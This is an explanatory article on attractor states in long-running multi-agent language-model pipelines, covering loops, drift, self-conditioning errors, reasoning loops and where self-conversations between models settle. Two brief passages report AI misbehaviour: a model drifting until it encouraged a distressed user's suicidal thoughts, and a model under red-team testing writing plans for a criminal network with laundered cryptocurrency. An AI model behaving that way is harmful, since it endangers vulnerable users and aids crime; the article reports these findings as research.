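# Attractor States in Long-Running Multi-Agent Language-Model Pipelines

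## What an attractor state is, and how a multi-agent pipeline works

A language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it use tools, such as a web search or a code editor, and feeds the results back to it. A multi-agent pipeline uses several agents for one task, sometimes for hours or weeks. Some pipelines settle into a pattern, such as issuing the same plan repeatedly, and stay there. Researchers call a pattern of behaviour an attractor state, a term borrowed from mathematics, when runs reach it from different starting points and then tend to stay in it. The term became common after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that copies of Claude left to talk to each other often ended in what it called a "spiritual bliss" state.

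An attractor state can be harmless, as when a finished run answers every further prompt with "the work is complete". Harmful attractor states, in which the pattern continues without advancing the task, are called "degenerate". The simplest kind of attractor state is a persistent loop, in which an action, a message, or a short cycle of them repeats.

### One cycle of a pipeline

In many pipelines, a coordinator plans, assigns work and decides what happens next, and workers carry out the assigned tasks. The harness is the ordinary software that calls the models, runs their tools and passes messages between them. A run is one execution of the pipeline from start to stop, and its trace is the stored record of its messages, tool calls and results. A reviewer, either a person or another model, reads the trace and judges whether the run is on course.

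A cycle begins when the harness assembles the text the coordinator will read. This text must fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account when producing its next output. It usually includes the standing instructions, the user's request, the plan so far and any reports that have come back. The model keeps nothing else between calls, so anything missing from the window has no effect on the next decision unless the coordinator looks it up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a coordinator that saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the harness cuts text off once the window passes 200,000 tokens.

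The coordinator then writes an assignment, and the harness starts a worker with its own context window. The worker's results depend heavily on how the assignment is worded. Anthropic's early coordinators gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one worker explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A worker may run dozens of searches, but the coordinator sees only its final report.

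A reviewer may read the work before the coordinator goes on. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness for building applications that worked this way. Before each stretch of coding, the worker and the reviewer agreed in writing on criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one case. The reviewer then clicked through the running application as a user would, and sent the work back with comments if it scored below the threshold on any measure. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's January 2026 post from the software company Cursor, describes a judge agent that instead decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, with the next cycle starting fresh. Cursor's agents worked this way on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. These are developers' accounts of their own working pipelines, and they mostly lack controlled comparisons between designs.

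The coordinator acts again with the report and the verdict in its window, and the cycle repeats. As the window fills, the harness may apply compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so that the run can continue. In a reset, the harness instead clears the window and starts a new agent from a written handover note. Either way, text that the agents wrote earlier becomes part of what they read later, and this feedback makes the mathematics of attractors relevant.

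### Fixed points, cycles and basins

Dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies change under a fixed rule, writes a feedback process as

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

where x(t) is the state at step t, meaning everything that bears on what comes next, and F is the rule that turns one state into the next. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x. A cycle is a finite set of states that the process visits in order, over and over. The rule F(x) = 3.2x(1 − x), for instance, started almost anywhere between 0 and 1, ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the process ends up at a given attractor. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows towards the lowest point.

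John Milnor's lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion*, contain an example of a state that persists without being an attractor. Applying F(x) = x²(3 − 2x) repeatedly, starting from 0.4, gives 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and so on towards 0, while starting from 0.6 gives values that climb towards 1. A value that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards 0 or 1. So 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, but only 0 and 1 are attractors.

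Milnor's notes define an attracting set A by three conditions. The system's update rule must map A onto itself, states that start close enough to A must stay close to it (Lyapunov stability), and every state in some region around A must end up at A. None of these conditions follows from the others. Milnor gives a rule on a circle under which every starting point ends up at 0, but a point just past 0 travels all the way around the circle before returning. He also gives a rule under which points near 0 stay near 0 but mostly never reach it, because other fixed points cluster around it. After some evolutionary biologists objected to the word "attractor", Milnor cautioned that it describes where typical paths go and does not imply that any agency pulls them there.

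### When F contains a language model

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) applies the equation to language models by treating the state as a piece of text and F as a prompt template followed by a call to the model. With several agents, F becomes a network of such calls. Because the prompt is part of F, changing it changes where the process goes. When Tacheny had one model paraphrase a text repeatedly, the outputs settled into a narrow range of meanings, but when the same model had to negate the text each time, their meaning kept shifting. Both experiments used a single model, a much simpler arrangement than a pipeline.

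Two messages can differ in every word and still mean the same thing, so exact repetition is too strict a standard for text. Tacheny therefore compares meanings and distinguishes three regimes: contractive, where the outputs settle in one region; oscillatory, where they move among a few regions; and exploratory, where they settle nowhere. He does not claim that the classical stability theorems apply. Those theorems need smoothness conditions on F that nobody can verify for a language model, and an experiment covers only a finite number of steps.

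A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. With this randomness included, the equation becomes x(t+1) = F(x(t), ξ(t)), where ξ(t) is the random draw, and one starting state can lead to several different ends. Anthropic observed this in its research system, where agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts. Each starting state now has a probability of ending up in the pattern, rather than falling clearly inside or outside a basin. *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors* (Ruelle, 1981) had already proposed a new definition of attractors to fit those that experimenters observe under small random disturbances.

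*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model that reads only its own output as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a text that fits in the model's context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the number of possible texts is finite, on the order of T^K. Zekri and colleagues prove that this chain has a single long-run distribution, whatever the opening prompt. Taken literally, this means that no loop is permanent, because a model that samples its output always has some chance of producing text that leads out of the loop.

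That chance may be far too small to matter. In a toy model with two symbols and a three-token window, Zekri and colleagues found that the chain reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. A real model has vastly more states, and a real run is short by comparison. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, the guarantee disappears, because a deterministic rule on finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever.

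A working pipeline also reads web pages, test results and messages from users, which the proof does not cover. Its full state includes files and running jobs as well as the text in the coordinator's window. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), which models an agent's state with a random term of this kind, presents the attractor reading only as a heuristic, because outsiders cannot access a deployed system's true state space or transition rule. For pipelines, "attractor state" is therefore best taken as a claim about observed behaviour, namely that runs reach the state and stay there for a long time.

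### Three tests

A claim of that sort needs evidence from runs, and three tests translate the mathematical conditions into things an observer can check.

A pattern passes the reach test if runs arrive at it from different starts, such as different tasks, wording or random seeds. It need not capture every run. For reach, Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor requires only a positive probability that a randomly chosen start leads to it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) come close to an ideal application of this test. They ran 20-turn debates between copies of one model (self-play) and between different models (mixed-play). Across 20 topics, each model's self-play debates ended in their own region, and the models stayed separated when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in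 comparable regions. The evidence comes from conversations with no task to complete.

The stay test concerns how long runs remain in a state after reaching it. The chance of leaving on any one turn should be small, and a stay should be long compared with the time a run takes to get there. Debates that stop at turn 20 provide little evidence about this. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2026), by contrast, found incorrect states that were shallow and recoverable when it compared the state of the world implied by an agent's actions with the true state in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An agent can therefore be wrong about the world for a while without getting stuck in that error.

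The return test requires disturbing the run, for example by deleting the repeated messages, restarting a worker or adding a new instruction. The pattern passes if the run returns to it sooner than a fresh run would have reached it. Anthropic's application-building harness offers a partial example in a working pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context window filled, and compaction alone did not stop this, so the developers had to use full resets. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked this tendency. Few developers report deliberately disturbing a run and counting how often the pattern returns, so this test is the hardest to apply to published cases.

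### Drift, single errors and useful repetition

Drift is gradual movement away from the instructions or from earlier behaviour, and it may or may not end in an attractor state. A coordinator that slowly widens the scope of its project for 300 turns has drifted, even if no two of its plans are alike. Lin reports that Cursor still needs periodic fresh starts to combat drift, but this does not show whether the drifting runs were converging on anything.

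A run may recover from a single error on the next turn, so one error doesn't establish an attractor state. One of Anthropic's early agents made a bad decision when it started 50 workers for a simple query, but only repeated decisions of that kind across many runs would suggest an attractor state. Errors can also persist without any visible repetition, while each step looks sound. Song and Cai use the term "error avalanche" for an unbroken series of steps in which an agent has a wrong picture of the task, and they measure how far its actions can remain valid in themselves while that picture is wrong. On questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, this gap reached 0.857 at the agents' intermediate conclusions. A gap of 1 would mean that the actions were entirely valid and the picture entirely wrong.

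Repetition can also be what the task requires. An agent that checks every minute whether a two-hour job has finished will send the same query 120 times and receive the same answer nearly every time. Meanwhile the job is advancing, and the checks will stop when it finishes. If the job has crashed without reporting it, the agent may produce an identical trace, but the repetition is then degenerate. The state of the job distinguishes the two cases, and the messages don't show it. In Anthropic's design experiments, a worker and a reviewer repeated one cycle of drafting and criticism 5 to 15 times per run. For a museum website, the ninth round produced a polished but predictable page, and the tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional walk-through gallery. An observer who counted only the kinds of action would have seen no change between those rounds.

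### A worked example with two states

A small risk per turn adds up. Suppose, for example, that a run is always either working or looping. On each turn, a working run has a 1% chance of entering the loop, and a looping run has a 0.1% chance of leaving it. On average, a working run enters the loop after 100 turns and stays there for 1,000.

In the long run, entries and exits must balance. If p is the share of time a run spends in the loop, then 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.001 × p, which gives p = 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. The chance that a run has entered the loop at least once by turn t is 1 − 0.99^t. The chance that it is in the loop at turn t is 0.909 × (1 − 0.989^t), which is slightly lower because some runs have left again.

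| Turn | Has entered at least once | Is in the loop now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 500 | 99% | 91% |

A developer who tests this pipeline for 50 turns will see most runs finish without trouble. Over 500 turns, the average run spends about three quarters of its time looping.

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Either cutting the chance of entry tenfold, to 0.001, or raising the chance of exit tenfold, to 0.01, brings the share down to 50%. The two changes have different effects in a run of limited length. By turn 500, only 39% of runs have entered the loop with the lower chance of entry, compared with 99% with the higher chance of exit. But with the higher chance of exit, runs stay in the loop for 100 turns on average instead of 1,000.

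The example easily passes the reach and stay tests but fails the strict return test, because a run pushed out of the loop re-enters it with probability 0.01, the same as for a run that was never in it. In a real pipeline, the repeated messages may still be in the context window after the interruption, which could make a return much more likely.

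## How a model's own text makes repetition more likely

Loops tend to get harder to escape the longer they last, because each repeat adds another copy of the repeated text to the context window. The evidence comes from experiments on single models, mostly with artificial tasks, not from working pipelines.

### Copying from earlier text

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, which researchers call induction heads, continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a coordinator's context window contains the message "Worker 3 has not replied", and the coordinator has just begun a new message with "Worker 3 has". Copying then takes four steps:

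1. A head in an early layer has already attached to each token some information about the token before it, so the earlier "not" carries a trace of "has".
2. An induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose trace matches the current token, "has", and finds the earlier "not".
3. The head passes "not" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.
4. The software adds "not" to the text, and the same search now leads from "not" to "replied".

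Each additional copy of the message gives the attention head another match with the same continuation. Copying usually helps the model predict text, because names and set phrases recur in most long documents.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly repetition reinforces itself. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 random strings of words. With one earlier copy in the context, over 90% of tokens were more likely than at their first appearance. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. This happened even with the meaningless random strings.

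Repetition raised a sentence's probability faster when the sentence was already probable, so a model at temperature zero tends to write the sentences that reinforce themselves most. Only 0.02% of sentences in the training text are consecutive repeats, so frequent examples there cannot explain the effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same opening words last time. Induction heads would copy in this way, but an experiment on output probabilities can't identify which heads are responsible.

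Training can weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues continued training their model on artificially repeated sentences with the penalty

−log(1 − |P(n) − λP(n−1)|)

where P(n) is the probability of a token in the nth copy and λ is a number below 1. The penalty is lowest when P(n) = λP(n−1). With λ at 0.5, for example, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. The retrained model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

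Later work found the same build-up in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that token probabilities were fairly ordinary at the start of a loop, then concentrated on the repeated text as the loop went on. They reproduced this in a small model trained from scratch on a route-finding puzzle. When one training example in 1,000 showed an endless loop, a model that had started to loop became more likely to continue with each repetition, with the probability rising towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A few web pages of heavily repeated text in the training data could have a similar effect on a full-sized model.

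### A worked example with a rising chance of repetition

In a hypothetical example, a coordinator has just sent a status request and has a 0.2 chance of repeating it in its next message. The chance rises to 0.5 after one repeat, 0.8 after two, and 0.95 after three or more.

If the chance of another repeat is fixed at p, the expected number of further repeats is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). At p = 0.95, this is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Working backwards from 19 gives the expected number at each earlier stage. After two repeats, another occurs with probability 0.8 and is followed by 19 more on average, so the expected number is 0.8 × (1 + 19) = 16.

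| Repeats so far | Chance of another | Expected further repeats | Expected further repeats if the chance stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 or more | 0.95 | 19 | 19 |

In 80% of cases, the coordinator never repeats the request. The 8% of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) that reach a third repeat produce about 93% of all repeated messages. A few test runs could easily include none of these cases.

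The table also shows that an intervention's effect depends on what it leaves in the context window. Deleting all the repeats lowers the expected number of further repeats from 19 to 1.9, provided that nothing else in the window carries the pattern. A new instruction that leaves the repeats in place has to counteract a 0.95 chance of another repeat, instead of a 0.2 chance.

### Rewriting the same text over and over

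A model can also repeat itself when it sees only its latest output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. In rounds 7 and 9, one sentence about the United States Senate began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard". In round 8, "serves as a safeguard" became "acts as a protection".

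The researchers measured the cycle by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A single direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, equivalent to a score of 0.32. A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone does not prove alternation. Stronger evidence comes from comparing every round with every other, which showed that the odd rounds resembled each other and so did the even ones.

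A two-step cycle makes sense for a paraphrasing task. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from reaching a fixed point, where it returns its input unchanged. But if B is a good paraphrase of A, A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model can alternate between them. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before last and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

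The cycle persisted despite higher temperatures, a random choice among four prompts, and switching between four models. Changing 5% of the text between rounds had modest effects. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Requiring more varied grammar in the prompt lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67.

However, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which favours convergence. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle, so a pipeline that uses the first output it samples may cycle less.

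Other tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text, 0.83 for clarifying it and 0.65 for making it more formal. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but that task has a two-step cycle built in. A coordinator's repeated refining of one plan is close to polishing, although the experiments did not include plans.

In Tacheny's experiment, whether the model's outputs settled into a cluster depended on the instruction. He ran an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for 50 rounds, starting from one sentence about music. When the model was told to paraphrase, consecutive outputs had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means the same meaning, and from round 21 to the end they stayed in one cluster. When it was told to negate the text instead, similarity mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed.

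Tacheny saw no alternation in the paraphrasing run, but this does not contradict Wang and colleagues. He measured meaning, so two versions that differed only in wording would look like one settled state. The number of clusters also ranged from one to five, depending on how strictly he defined them. He used a single starting sentence, which is weak support for a general rule about prompts, but the result does show that a reasoning model can settle in this way. The evidence for the two-step cycle in wording is weaker for current systems, since the newest models Wang and colleagues used were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

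### Errors that lead to more errors

Models can also continue patterns other than phrases. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a history of mistakes makes new mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

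If a model had a constant 1% risk of error per step, its chance of making no errors would fall below one half at step 69. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of making no errors fell below one half within 15 turns, so its accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

The decline in accuracy could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history whose error rate they controlled, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when the whole history was correct, which is an effect of length. It dropped further as the error rate rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

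Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. At turn 100, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents working on ALFWorld's household tasks, GAIA's questions and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Ko and Geiping mention a related effect, being trapped by conversation history, which they attribute to Simhi and colleagues (2026).

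Reasoning made a large difference. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently. Removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without a thinking mode, which is consistent with the second reason. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The result for thinking models comes from one model family on one simple task, so it may not apply to agents whose earlier errors have changed files or plans.

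### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to a personality shift, towards a personality that makes errors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such shifts by looking inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, and Lu's team wanted to measure how far a model has moved from that default.

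They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. While the model answered, they recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They then averaged these for each role and for the model's normal behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference

a = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the roles)

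and the position of a model's activations along a shows how close it is to its default. The axis closely matched the main direction in which the roles differed from one another, and that direction was nearly the same in all three models.

Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. In conversations, coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own processes led to drift. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' abilities, which suggests that the axis helps cause the behaviour.

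These conversations also contained the user's messages, so the drift can't be attributed to the model's own text alone. Well-defined tasks kept the models from drifting far along this axis, so a coordinator that only assigns work might drift little. One that starts discussing its own performance could drift more. However, Lu and colleagues tested conversations, not pipelines, and their results may not hold for models with far more than 70 billion parameters.

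### Loops in a model's reasoning

Thinking protected Qwen3 from errors in earlier turns, but a model's reasoning also becomes part of its input as it writes, and loops can form there. Pipis and colleagues tested nine openly available reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

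Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from the larger QwQ-32B's responses, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of the larger model's probabilities would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51% of attempts) than on easy ones (13%).

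They use a small calculation to explain one way a model can fall into a loop. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones spreads the 70% evenly across all five, giving each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most likely single action, so at temperature zero the model always goes back. More generally, if going back has probability p and there are n indistinguishable steps, a loop forms whenever p > (1 − p)/n. In the route-finding puzzle, a small model with this problem reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases at temperature zero, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

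Loops also formed when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training examples took five paths equally often, but the trained model slightly favoured some of them and kept returning to those. Its top choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and its second choice in 60%. The model never took the second-choice path, so copying past choices can't fully explain the persistence. Training on examples that favoured untried paths removed the loops at temperature zero. Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after discovering a data-processing error, and their main conclusions held.

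Errors in learning therefore make a loop more likely to start, and the growing probability of repeated text makes the loop harder to leave. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B restated the same fact about sorted pairs of letters until it reached its length limit. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before the final loop, it made substantial progress.

Raising the temperature removes most loops but does not correct the learning errors. One version of the puzzle with the hard step used training examples that sometimes included wrong paths. In that version, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

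Pipis and colleagues note that looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models. For example, the reasoning version of Phi-4 looped often, while the ordinary version rarely did. Some additional reinforcement learning made little difference. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. They suspect that a model of any size will loop on problems that are hard enough for it, but they did not test this.

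## What two models settle into when they talk for many turns

When two models talk, each one's output becomes the other's input, so a pattern can build up between them as well as within one model's text. The evidence comes from conversations, most of them without a task, and from simulated safety tests, not from working pipelines.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing published at its release. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often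 with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

The 90–100% figure covers only the shift to discussing consciousness. Ko and Geiping apply a figure of over 90% to the whole progression, but Anthropic's card gives only "most" for the later stage.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%, 54 times on average. The spiral emoji's average of 15 uses per conversation is misleading, because it appeared in only 16.5% of them and a single conversation contained 2,725, about 90% of the total.

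When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual stage. The later stages may therefore depend on software that keeps requesting messages after the copies would have ended the conversation.

In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, the model still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one test, where an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, the model's early replies contained plans for a criminal network with darknet nodes and laundered cryptocurrency, and its last ones were short lines of Buddhist-style verse. Assigning a task seems to make the state less common, but the tests also differed from the free conversations in partner and length, so the task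 may not explain the whole difference.

### Later Claude models

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models, using different wordings of an instruction to act freely. The blissful ending, with affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

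Other end states replaced the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of the copies' own inability to conclude. In one, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to end the conversation. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word, but more farewells and emoji followed.

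The main topics changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and half of Mythos Preview's were mainly about uncertainty. Mythos Preview usually opened by asking what the other copy's experience was like, so its conversations about uncertainty were close to conversations about consciousness, and the subject may have changed less than these percentages make it seem.

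Some of these conversations began with a small, self-assigned task, but the models drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic describes a general lack of direction in conversations without an outside objective.

A stable pattern can also form when the partner contributes almost nothing. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi", its first seven or so replies were confused. The model then settled on some form of entertainment, such as a serial story, and elaborated on it for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or just "hi".

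Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on self-conversations. It does cover a different kind of loop, in which the model retries an identical failed action many times, and reports very few cases of this in a review of training data.

### Other developers' models

In an informal experiment in February 2026, a researcher had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns, and did this with models from many developers. The researcher told each copy that it was a helpful assistant and ran the conversation with five different opening prompts. Most of the commercial models each had their own kind of ending, which was roughly the same for all five prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed systems and wrote specifications, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented cosmic words. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

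GPT-5.2's pattern was hard to prevent. When the opening prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies began normally but later got stuck in a loop. An instruction forbidding the usual system design delayed the pattern, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a full branching decision procedure. With both the climbing prompt and the ban, the conversation stayed on climbing in three runs, but the late turns analysed climbing accidents much as an engineer would trace a system failure.

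Pairing different models produced new material before the conversation wound down. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant and a ritual for it. Sonnet then wrote that they were probably in a loop, but the conversation still faded into silence.

The researcher also tested Olmo, an openly available model, using checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. An early checkpoint from this stage repeated bullet points about safety policy. At a later one, all five conversations repeated whole paragraphs in exact two-step cycles. The next stage trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, and the conversations after it were more varied. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, conversations between early checkpoints covered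 physics and biology, but after 2,300 steps, four of the five conversations ended in sparse, meditative phrases. The finished Olmo models had no single end state, although some of their conversations got stuck in repeated goodbyes.

Readers of the experiment objected that openings such as "This is an open-ended space. Go wherever feels right" may encourage a spiritual tone, and one suggested more clinical wording. The researcher replied that the climbing prompt had led to similar results, but this applies only to GPT-5.2. Another reader noticed that the Claude Opus 4.5 copies seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AI systems from the start, although this wasn't in the stated instructions. The researcher may have used a different system prompt for those runs.

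The first objection also applies to Anthropic's experiments, which used nearly the same openings, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence that their wording doesn't matter.

One reader ran about 30 conversations between copies of GPT-4o and mostly got repeated bullet points about technology. Another reported that copies starting with an established mystical persona reliably developed an elaborate mystical style. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that one model can have several end states, each reached from different starting points.

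### Two models with no assistant training

All the models so far had at least some training as assistants. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, which have learned only to continue text. They used Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion), and gave neither any instructions. Both models wrote once per turn for 25 turns, each continuing the other's latest output with at most 50 new tokens.

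The researchers started 50 conversations with opening sentences from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and GPT-4o, ten from each. They counted by hand 35 conversations that became repetitive within 25 turns. One began with the oddness of train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended up listing local places the writer liked to visit. Repetition began at widely varying points but usually lasted until the final turn. The other 15 conversations never entered a loop, though some drifted far from their subject or switched abruptly to computer code.

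With 50 conversations, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be from about 56% to 81%. The rate also depends heavily on the design. Each model saw at most 50 tokens from its partner, so one repeated phrase could fill everything it read. A chat model that sees the whole conversation and its original instructions has more text to draw on, but its context window also collects more copies of any repeated text.

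### Where debates between copies end

Most of these studies rely on people or word counts to decide which conversations are alike, but Ko and Geiping measured the similarity directly. In their debates, each side received a short viewpoint for or against a topic, such as free college or zoos, and the first message was a neutral remark. Because of cost, they ran Claude Opus 4.5 only against itself, for 10 turns instead of 20.

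They converted every response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that the remaining differences would mostly reflect the models and their roles. The endpoint of a debate is the embedding of its final response.

Their basin separation score compares the spread of a model's endpoints with the distance to its closest rival:

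S(A) = min over B of d²(A,B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance from model A's endpoints to their centre, and d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

However, every possible score is at least 1. If D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, expanding the squares gives

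d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

and therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

for the closest rival B. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. A stricter measure is D²/W(A), the squared distance between the centres relative to the model's own spread, which follows from the spreads and scores that Ko and Geiping report. The table also shows how much each model's endpoints on different topics spread out between the first and last turns, where a value below 1 means that they moved closer together.

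| Model | Separation score S | D²/W(A) | Final spread ÷ initial spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.1 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.7 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.6 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.3 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.3 | 1.51 |

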